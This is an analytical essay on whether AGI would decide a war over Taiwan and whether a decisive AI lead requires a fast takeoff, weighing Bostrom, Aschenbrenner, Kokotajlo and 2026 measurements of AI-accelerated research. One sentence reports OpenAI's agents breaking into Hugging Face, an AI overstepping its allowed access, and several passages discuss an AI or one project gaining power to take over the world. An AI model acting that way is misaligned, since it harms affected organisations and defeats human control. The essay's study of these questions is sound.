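# Whether AGI Would Decide a War over Taiwan, and Whether a Decisive AI Lead Needs a Fast Takeoff

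## What is being asked, and the terms it turns on

Taiwan is a self-governing island democracy that China's government claims as its territory and has reserved the right to take by force. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that skilled people do. Forecasters often put both a conflict over Taiwan and the arrival of AGI within the next decade or so. Some writers on AI link the two, expecting that whichever of the United States and China reaches AGI first will also decide the island's future. Others think the two are much less connected, because a war in the Taiwan Strait would depend on ships, missiles and distance.

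*The Latent Military Realities of the Coming Taiwan Crisis*, a draft essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, lists things that could upset a forecast of a war between the United States and China: drones, submarines, the possible obsolescence of aircraft carriers, stealth bombers, the unknown competence of two militaries that have not fought an equal in a long time, and finally AGI. The author calls AGI "the greatest wildcard of them all" but declines to speculate about its military implications. The essay is rough in places. For instance, it gives China about 200 nuclear warheads, while *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026), a summary of the US Defense Department's most recent assessment, gives more than 600. But the reticence about AGI is easy to understand, because asking what AGI would do to a war over Taiwan involves three separate questions.

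### Three questions in one

AGI could decide a war over Taiwan only if it exists when the war happens, one side has a much better version than the other, and that advantage is enough to change the result. Someone can accept any one of these conditions and doubt the others. AGI might arrive years after the war is over. It might arrive in time but be about equally good on both sides. Or one side might have far better AI and still lose because it has too few ships or missiles.

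The probability that AGI decides the war is the probability that it exists by then, times the probability of a large gap given that it exists, times the probability that such a gap changes the result. For example, if someone gives each step an even chance, the overall probability is one in eight. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still think AGI is unlikely to decide the war.

Each link also has a complication. AGI could exist in a company's data centre while generals and ministers ignore it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues similarly that there is a decent chance of a conflict before either government takes AGI seriously, although most AI forecasts assume that a fight over Taiwan would be largely about AI. Even a huge lead would not change the result if it belonged to the side that would have won anyway.

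AI that falls short of AGI might also matter a great deal. Eric Drexler, who writes on advanced technology, finds it "extremely implausible" that high-level AI would appear without earlier systems that an ingenious and well-resourced group could already use to decisive effect. His remark appears in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of informal notes. If he is right, AI could still affect the war even if AGI comes too late for it.

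### Taiwan, and the kinds of war it might face

Taiwan has been governed separately from mainland China since 1949, when the Communist Party won the Chinese Civil War and founded the People's Republic of China. The defeated government of the Republic of China withdrew to the island, which it had taken over from Japan in 1945. *Taiwan* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, reports that the island was under martial law until 1987 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996, and that the presidency has passed peacefully between the two main parties three times since 2000. About 23.3 million people now live under Taiwan's government.

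The People's Republic has never ruled Taiwan, but it holds that the island is an inalienable part of China. In a 2022 white paper, cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan*, it called resolving the matter a "historic mission" of the Communist Party. President Xi Jinping has said that China will strive for peaceful unification but "will never promise to renounce the use of force".

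The United States deliberately leaves it uncertain whether it would fight. Until 1979 it recognised the government in Taipei and had a defence treaty with it. It then recognised Beijing instead and moved to end the treaty, and Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act. The act provides for supplying Taiwan with defensive arms and makes it US policy to keep the capacity to resist an attack on the island, but leaves open whether American forces would use that capacity. This policy is called "strategic ambiguity". The American Conservative's *Should Strategic Ambiguity Be Saved?* (2026) explains that the doubt is supposed to deter China from invading and Taiwan from declaring independence.

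Presidents have strained the policy in both directions. Joe Biden said repeatedly that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time the White House walked the statement back. Donald Trump, in Beijing in May 2026, said he was not looking to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war, and called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that he was holding up "a very good negotiating chip". The Los Angeles Times' *Taiwan fears Trump will speak off-script on its fate in Beijing* (2026) reported that a White House official had insisted before the trip that policy towards Taiwan had not changed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress the same in June.

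The debate over who leads in AI is mostly about the United States and China, but the war might be between China and Taiwan alone. An American lead would affect the war only to the extent that American forces joined it or Taiwan's forces received American systems.

"War over Taiwan" can also mean several things. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, describes four options that China's leaders are probably weighing: coercion short of war, which would combine cyberattacks and limited strikes with economic and diplomatic pressure; a campaign of missile and air strikes; a blockade; and an amphibious invasion. China might well combine some of these, as Erickson points out, but the blockade and the invasion are the most useful to contrast here.

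In a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft would cut off Taiwan's imports for weeks or months. China would probably also fire missiles at the island, and its troops might seize some of the outlying islets. It would be trying to make Taiwan's government negotiate or surrender without having to land troops on the main island.

An invasion would need much more. Chinese forces would have to win and keep control of the air and sea, break through the shore defences, hold a beachhead, and then bring over enough troops and supplies to seize key territory. The Department of War considers an invasion China's most decisive option and one of the most complicated and difficult operations its military could attempt. It also judges that China almost certainly lacks the conventional air and sea transport for a large landing, which may be why its navy trains with civilian ferries.

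Whether AGI would decide a war over Taiwan may depend on whether the war is an invasion or a blockade. In an invasion, better targeting could matter within hours, because the defenders win if they sink enough ships before too many troops land. The outcome of a blockade depends heavily on how long people in Taiwan will tolerate shortages and whether other countries try to break through, and better software affects both less directly. But a blockade could last for months, long enough for either side's AI to change.

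### AGI, takeoff and diffusion

When AGI arrives depends on how it is defined, and definitions vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, uses the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform, many of which are manual. Under a definition limited to intellectual work, an AI that wrote software and planned supply lines as well as any professional could count as AGI before any robot could repair a damaged ship, which is a large difference for a navy. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Some experts set the bar higher, at more than the combined intelligence of humanity.

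Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last days to months. A gradual takeoff, which many writers call soft or slow, would be spread over years and across many developers. People who expect a fast takeoff usually argue that once AI systems can do AI research, they will speed up the development of their successors, which will then do the research even faster.

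Those labels conflate speed, meaning how long the whole rise takes, with continuity, meaning whether the rise happens without sudden steps. Progress can be both continuous and very fast. Suppose that capability doubles every month. Each new system is recognisably an improved version of the last, yet after a year the newest is 4,096 times as capable as the first. Progress can also be discontinuous with hardly any speed afterwards, as in a single leap followed by ten flat years. The notes on Issawiki describe the terms "soft" and "hard" takeoff as misleading for much this reason, and prefer to ask separately about the shape of progress before takeoff and the speed of takeoff itself.

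A leap in AI capability may leave a rival with nothing comparable and no warning. If progress is smooth, the rival has a slightly older system, and how much worse that system is depends on how fast progress is.

How long the rival stays behind depends partly on diffusion, the spread of a technology to others through publication, sale, copying, theft, staff changing employers, and independent rediscovery. Diffusion gives a state access to a technology, but adoption, which means putting it to use in an economy or an armed force, takes further work. A state can have access for years without much adoption. For example, an army may hold a copy of an excellent model but have no secure network to run it on, no officers who trust it, and no weapons that can take its instructions.

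### Winning a campaign and dominating the world

Much of the writing on AGI and power concerns what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect AI to confer this advantage believe the leading power could neutralise any adversary quickly, while losing little or nothing itself, and then stay dominant permanently.

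Winning a war over Taiwan takes far less. A local military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to win one campaign, would do. In the Falklands War of 1982, for example, Britain had enough of an advantage to retake the islands from Argentina, but it came out of the war unable to dictate terms to anyone else.

Deciding a local war requires much less than dominating the world, for several reasons. The winner has to defeat only the forces that can reach the fight. The advantage has to last only as long as the campaign, so a lead that disappears a year later may still be enough to land an army or prevent a landing. Nuclear weapons make the largest difference. A government seeking world domination would have to find, destroy or intercept nearly all of its rivals' warheads, or frighten their owners into never using them. A campaign over Taiwan could end with both the American and Chinese arsenals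 intact, provided neither government was willing to use them over the island.

Chinese military planning already distinguishes between the two standards. According to the Department of War, China's military goals for 2027 include "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan but only "strategic counterbalance" against the United States.

Some of the confusion may come from the word "decisive", which is used for both standards, as in the phrase "strategic decisive victory". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote at length, thinks it plausible that in a rapid takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and he means decisive against everyone, including nuclear powers. A power that could dominate the world could also win in the Taiwan Strait, but winning there would not show that it could dominate the world. A reader can therefore reject Aschenbrenner's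 claim and still think a lead in AI would matter over Taiwan, or accept that better AI could help sink an invasion fleet without concluding that AGI would let its owner dominate the world.

### Lead in time and lead in capability

People measure a lead in time or in capability, and arguments often go wrong when they switch between the two. A lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A lead in capability is how much more the leader can do than the follower at the same moment.

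If capability grows by steady doubling, one formula connects them. The follower today stands where the leader stood one lag ago, and since then the leader has doubled its capability as many times as the doubling time fits into the lag. So:

capability ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If capability doubles once a year and the follower lags by six months, the leader is half a doubling ahead, or about 1.4 times as capable (2^0.5). The table shows this case and two with faster growth, then how long the lag would have to be to produce a 64-fold gap.

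| Capability doubles every | Ratio at a six-month lag | Lag needed for a ratio of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 6 years |
| 6 months | 2 | 3 years |
| 1 month | 64 | 6 months |

The middle column shows why a fast takeoff is a worry. If a follower stays exactly six months behind while the doubling time shrinks from a year to a month, it goes from slightly worse than the leader to hopelessly outclassed. The right-hand column matters just as much for whether a decisive lead needs a fast takeoff, because it shows that slow progress can open the same gap if something keeps the follower back for years instead of months.

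The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant over the lag, that both sides are on the same curve and, most importantly, that one scale can measure capability. This last assumption is doubtful for systems that are good at some things and poor at others. A country might lead in software that breaks into networks but trail in software that guides drones, and then no single ratio would describe the gap between it and its rival. A ratio in capability also doesn't convert into a ratio in military strength. Even if it made sense to say that one side's AI planned missile strikes 64 times as well as the other's, that side would have no more missiles to allot than before.

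## The view that a rapid AI breakthrough would decide the matter

Some writers expect one country's lead in AI to grow so large, so quickly, that the balance of ships and missiles in the Taiwan Strait would hardly matter. They think the first country to go through a fast takeoff will have weapons no other country can counter.

### How the idea developed

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than people at all such work would therefore design better machines than people could, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. The sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising a newer name for the process, recursive self-improvement.

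In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code could go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly capable while one small project still controlled it, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He compared humans with chimpanzees, which have far less power over the world although their brains are only a few times smaller than ours. Hanson expected many firms and countries to improve together, trading and copying as they had with earlier technologies. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarises the view that people associate with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, in which one AI, built by one project, improves itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage.

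Bostrom gave the idea more structure in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. At first people supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom called the crossover point, much of it comes from the AI, so each improvement also increases the effort behind the next one. He also expected recalcitrance to fall, and concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book and disputes it.

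Bostrom then asked whether the leading project could pull far enough ahead to dominate the world. Katja Grace (2014) reports in *Superintelligence 7* that in the historical cases he looked at, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff would turn such a head start into a larger lead in capability, even if the follower's takeoff began before the leader's had finished.

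For example, suppose the leader's first doubling in capability takes six months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The follower goes through the same process six months later.

| Months since the leader's takeoff began | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 10.5 | 8 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 11.25 | 16 | 1.8 | 8.7 |

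The follower never falls further behind in time, but by the last row the leader is nearly nine times as capable. The doublings can't keep speeding up like this forever, because capability would become infinite after twelve months. If the leader stops improving, it has only six months to use its advantage before the follower catches up.

Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. His main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the lopsided result to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, sensors, stealth and other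 technology. He argues that superintelligent researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was.

He thinks such a lead would probably work even against nuclear forces, because better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage them, and automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

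Aschenbrenner's comparison supports a lead of years much better than a lead of months. A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress per year, so a three-year lead equals 30 years of technology, as in the Gulf War, but a six-month lead equals only five. His claim that "mere months" could be enough relies on a faster explosion and on what the first superintelligent systems could do before anyone had deployed them widely. His examples are hacking that shuts down an opponent's armed forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and engineered bioweapons. Of these, only hacking needs no new hardware.

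### The argument in five steps

Neither Bostrom nor Aschenbrenner sets the case out as a list, but it comes to this:

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research.
2. Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so capability doubles in less and less time.
3. One country goes through the steepest part of this growth while its rival is still near the bottom.
4. Superhuman research gives that country weapons or cyberattacks that the rival cannot answer.
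5. The leader uses them, or makes a believable threat to, before the rival catches up.

To take over research, AI would have to choose problems and judge results as well as write code and run experiments. If people still have to do some of these tasks, those tasks limit how fast the research can go. The doubling time can keep shrinking only if better AI increases research output faster than discoveries get harder to make, and if there are enough chips to test the ideas.

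A country can go through the period of fastest progress alone only if its rival can't steal the results. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal the trained model, start its own intelligence explosion with the copy, and perhaps finish first by taking fewer precautions. RAND, an American research organisation, treats it as an open question whether rivals would wear down an early lead in AGI or the leader could make it permanent.

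The leader also has to act, and a government might not realise what its companies have built, might not trust it, or might not want a war. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a group of people to use it to take control of the world. If so, an advantage held by an American president and Congress is less likely to lead to world domination than the same advantage held by a machine acting for itself.

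The leader may also have to pause for safety. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years partly so that the United States could use some of it to make its systems safe. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. A pause that short hardly matters while capability doubles once a year, but if capability doubled every month, a rival that kept going would gain on the leader by a factor of about 1.4.

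The argument is weakest at the step from research to weapons, at least if the lead is only a few months. After designing a better submarine detector, a country would still have to build it, then produce thousands and place them in the right stretches of sea. Cyberattacks avoid most of this work, which is why much of the case that a short lead would be decisive depends on them. But a cyberattack strong enough to disarm a major power would have to work the first time, on many separate military networks, some of which have no connection to the internet. Nothing AI companies published in 2026 comes close to showing this capability.

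In a war over Taiwan, though, an attack that confused the command of a landing force for a week might be enough to defeat an invasion, even if the victim later recovered completely. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and considers such a jump unlikely. His estimate seriously weakens the idea that a small project could dominate the world, but it matters much less for the United States or China, which each already have a large share of the world's industry and would only need to win one campaign.

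### How much of AI research AI does

The early steps of the argument were largely speculative when Bostrom wrote. By late 2026 there is evidence on them, most of it from the AI companies themselves.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research staff were running AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But an hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a person's. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up very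 little of the agents' output. OpenAI hopes to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic rates AI involvement in its own research on a scale from none to full autonomy. In August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The company found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

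If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the real gain could be larger. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe that it was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

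Staff are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic framed the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

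METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's confidential research and unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark results had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but warned that this figure was uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the 80% is right, AI alone raised the pace of improvement to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, which fits Anthropic's belief that the gain was less than double.

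This is the best outside evidence so far, but nobody else can check its most important part. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and a finding that its AI was speeding up its own development was unlikely to deter investors.

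AI is doing a lot of AI research, and probably speeding it up by somewhat less than a factor of two. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important stages of training a model, and full automation would have to include those stages.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

An acceleration can happen once and then stop. The intelligence explosion that Good described requires each gain to produce another at least as large. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what this would take. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone can keep speeding up progress, without growth in the number of researchers, the supply of chips or any other outside input.

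Their condition is a product of three quantities. One is how much algorithmic progress comes from extra research effort, which they put at about 1. Another is how much capability rises as algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. The remaining quantity is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and they have almost no data on it. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the product has to exceed 1:

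1 × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The unknown gain therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

To see how close this is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude sped up their work about fourfold. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point; at 15% a point, the speed-up would have been more than ninefold. The economists think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If the true speed-up was twofold, the gain was only about 4% a point.

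On these numbers, the feedback is real but too weak to sustain itself. But the numbers are very rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, such as shortages of data and of compute for experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

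A country that had automated AI research could still be held back by a shortage of chips. Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit that depends on the available training compute. If compute then stopped growing, progress would stop at that limit, however many automated researchers were at work.

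Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about getting past bottlenecks. In their simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. Part of the feedback in their model is economic, because higher output pays for more research. Even if they are right, six years is a long time for a rival to watch and respond. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveys the experiments to date and finds that some systems have become better at improving themselves in limited settings, but finds no proof yet that they can do so reliably and at an accelerating rate.

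Faster progress is also poor evidence that the feedback has become self-sustaining. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop, and such a loop can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. METR's factor of 1.9 could therefore reflect either a temporary spurt or the start of an explosion.

Even a real intelligence explosion might be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect self-sustaining acceleration to come first in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as software and mathematics, with slower progress in messier subjects. Breaking into a network is closer to the quickly checked tasks, because the attacker soon finds out whether it worked, while tracking submarines or keeping ships supplied under fire is closer to the messier ones. This makes Aschenbrenner's cyber route more plausible than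 his others and weakens the claim that a leader would be ahead in everything at once.

### What would happen to Taiwan

If the view is right, the outcome of a war over Taiwan depends mainly on when the war happens. A war before the breakthrough would go much as it would today, but after the breakthrough, whoever was ahead in AI could decide the result.

If the United States were ahead and China's leaders knew it, they would have little reason to launch an invasion they expected to lose within days. If the war had already started, American forces might disable the networks directing the landing. If China were ahead, it could tell Taiwan's government that no help could get through, and perhaps take the island without a fight.

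Deterrence of this kind would be harder than it sounds. A government can display an aircraft carrier, but a cyberattack works best when the target doesn't know about it. If Washington demonstrated its new ability, China could start repairing the weaknesses the attack relied on, but if it kept the ability secret, China's leaders might invade believing they could win.

The breakthrough might also make the dispute over Taiwan a minor matter. Aschenbrenner writes that the AGI race is about more than "the advantage in some far-flung proxy war", because he expects the winner to be able to set terms for everyone. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept limits on dangerous technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs. He doesn't say whether those affairs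 would include Taiwan. Beijing insists that they do, so even a complete American victory in AI could leave the island's future to negotiation.

His essay discusses Taiwan mostly because of timing and chips. In 2024, he noticed that people expected both AGI and China's readiness to invade around 2027. He compared the island to Berlin in 1960, if Berlin had had most of the world's uranium under it. But he doesn't work through an invasion or a blockade, and his claim that superintelligence would decide a war over Taiwan rests entirely on his claim that it would decide any war.

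### Whether rivals would have time to react

A takeoff slow enough for other governments to notice gives them time to respond. They could invest heavily in their own AI, steal the leader's, form alliances against the leader or attack its data centres. Christiano agrees with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. But he would be "quite surprised" if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

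So far he looks right about the lack of surprise, because anyone in Beijing who follows AI can read about Western companies' progress toward automating AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reprinted a statement from people at the main Western AI companies who believe they could be close to automating AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace that work. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and chief scientists from several of the companies.

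Bostrom's supporters can reply that a warning is useful only to a government that believes it and can act in time. In September 2026, Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Even a government that took them seriously might need years to build chip factories and power stations. According to a reader's comment under Grace's post, Bostrom also argued that a rival watching the leader closely could still need months to change its approach. If capability was doubling every month by then, the rival would fall much further behind in that time.

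The reply is strongest if takeoff is very fast, but then the leader would have little time to build anything. In three months, China could not replace its computer networks, and the United States could not build a new fleet of drones. Both would fight mostly with the forces they already had, so the leader's advantage would depend on what its AI could do with software and existing weapons. Over three years the leader could build much more, but its rival would also have that time to respond.

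## The argument that gradual progress could still give one power a decisive lead

A rival that has years to respond may still respond too slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that even if progress were gradual and spread across many companies and countries, one of them could still become able to take over the world. He has since found a serious mistake in his argument. The corrected version doesn't rule out a decisive lead, but it shows how much of the world's progress the leader would have to make and how long the leader would have to keep that progress secret.

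### Gradual progress can still be very fast

In *Takeoff speeds*, a well-known case for expecting a gradual takeoff, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. That version would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as AGI would bring. Others will therefore have something close to the best system when it arrives. According to a guess in the Issawiki notes, this is why he expects no single winner. The runners-up could fight back fairly well and would soon reach the winner's current level, although the winner would have moved on by then.

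Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, contrasts this with Bostrom's usage, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. So a takeoff that is slow in Christiano's sense could be faster than anything in economic history, and a lag of a year or two might leave a country far behind.

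### Kokotajlo's argument of 2019

Kokotajlo had heard Christiano say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He accepted this as his premise and asked how it would affect the balance of power.

Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. He made this more precise with Elo ratings, which compare the strength of chess players. A player rated 400 points above another should win about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland, and that the Axis powers in 1941 stood about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them roughly a 15% chance of winning. He also guessed that the Germany of 1939, if moved back to 1910 with everything in it, would have stood about 400 points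 above the whole world.

His main examples are ships and aircraft. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete about a decade later. By obsolete he means that one new ship could defeat the entire old fleet. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, he says, the newer planes could shoot down as many of the older ones as their ammunition allowed. He also points to the colonial empires, in which small countries with better technology beat much larger ones.

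Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and the examples don't quite establish the claim. Winning a dogfight is much easier than conquering a continent. Germany in 1939 depended on imported fuel and raw materials, and Europe in 1910 might not have produced enough petrol to keep German tanks moving. In 2001 the United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in military technology and drove them from power within weeks, but the Taliban retook Afghanistan 20 years later. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War at 20 to 30 years, but its victory was limited to one region.

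A single Elo rating also leaves out where the war takes place. Chinese forces would be much stronger in the Taiwan Strait, close to their own bases, than off the coast of California. Two countries could each be favoured to win a war fought near their own territory.

If a 30-year lead really was enough, though, the same arithmetic applies as in Aschenbrenner's argument. A three-year lead would be enough if progress were ten times as fast as before, and a lead of about four months would be enough if it were a hundred times as fast. Kokotajlo thought leads of this size were already fairly common in technology, and that the best-funded projects were often about a year ahead of the next one.

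Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue that a project could pull away from the rest of the world without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project either publishes its ideas or keeps them secret. Suppose the world finds 100 ideas a year. The leader finds ten and keeps them secret, while everyone else publishes the other 90. After five years the leader can use all 500 ideas, while its rivals can use only the 450 that were published.

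This depends on the leading project keeping its secrets. Kokotajlo argued that a 10- to 100-fold acceleration in technology would not bring a similar acceleration in leaks and successful spying, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. He noted that the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build its first atomic bomb, even with spies inside the American project. He also thought that investors or a government could fund a secretive project for several years, as Google's parent company was then funding DeepMind, an AI laboratory losing about a billion dollars a year.

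In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The best of them is a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months by about halfway through. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, they would equal only 5 to 50 years, so his range requires progress to have sped up further by then. He put the probability at 30% or more that a gradual takeoff would leave one project, or one AI, able to take over the world if it chose.

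*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, supports the idea that keeping progress secret helps. It models AI firms whose new capabilities become visible and profitable only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly. But the firm also has to wait longer to profit from its discoveries.

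Other countries might unite against a leader that took their ideas and shared none of its own. Kokotajlo replied that a coalition to share AI research would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends much more on a few exceptional people talking face to face. This reply is less convincing now than it was in 2019, because AI systems do a good deal of AI research themselves and need enormous numbers of chips, which an alliance can pool or withhold. He also replied that a successful coalition would itself be a project that could have the decisive lead. This is a weak defence of the idea that one company could dominate the world, but an adequate defence of the idea that an American-led alliance could gain a decisive lead over China.

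### The mistake

A few months later Kokotajlo realised that he had mistakenly measured a lead in secret ideas in one part of the argument and in years in another, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

He compares the leader and follower to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project relies entirely on its own ideas. If the leader instead finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were providing 90% of both cars' acceleration. The leading car still gains a little distance, but its lead in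 seconds shrinks sharply.

A three-year lead at the start of a takeoff doesn't stay a three-year lead by default. Nobody turned a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century, and according to the *Review*, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard unless the leader produces much of the world's progress itself.

Kokotajlo recommended leaving his original post out of a collection of LessWrong's best writing from 2019. One commenter thought this was too harsh, because a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but said his main argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the more widely progress is shared, the harder it is for anyone to get that far ahead.

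He still thinks that the lead a country needs, measured in years, gets shorter as technology speeds up, and that leads of a few months to three years are common. He also still thinks that a single company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. He admits he is confused, because sudden takeovers look difficult in his corrected model but seem to him common in history.

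Another commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on a lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and said there was probably a better model based on ideas. He would have liked evidence that the number of years needed for a decisive lead had fallen as the world produced more ideas per year.

If a war started tomorrow, the leader's forces would fight with whatever it knows and the enemy doesn't, so its lead in ideas seems a better measure of what it could do than its lead in time. The lead in time is better for judging how long the advantage will last, which matters less for winning a short campaign than for ruling the world.

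### How much secrecy a decisive lead would take

The numbers that follow are an illustration, and are not Kokotajlo's. Let one unit be all the new ideas that the world found in a year at the old pace. Suppose that a decisive lead requires 30 units of secret ideas, and that the leader starts with 3. Progress then becomes *k* times as fast, so the world finds *k* units a year. The leader keeps a share *s* of all these new ideas to itself, which adds *k* × *s* units a year to its lead. It needs another 27 units, so if nothing leaks:

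years until the lead is decisive = 27 / (*k* × *s*)

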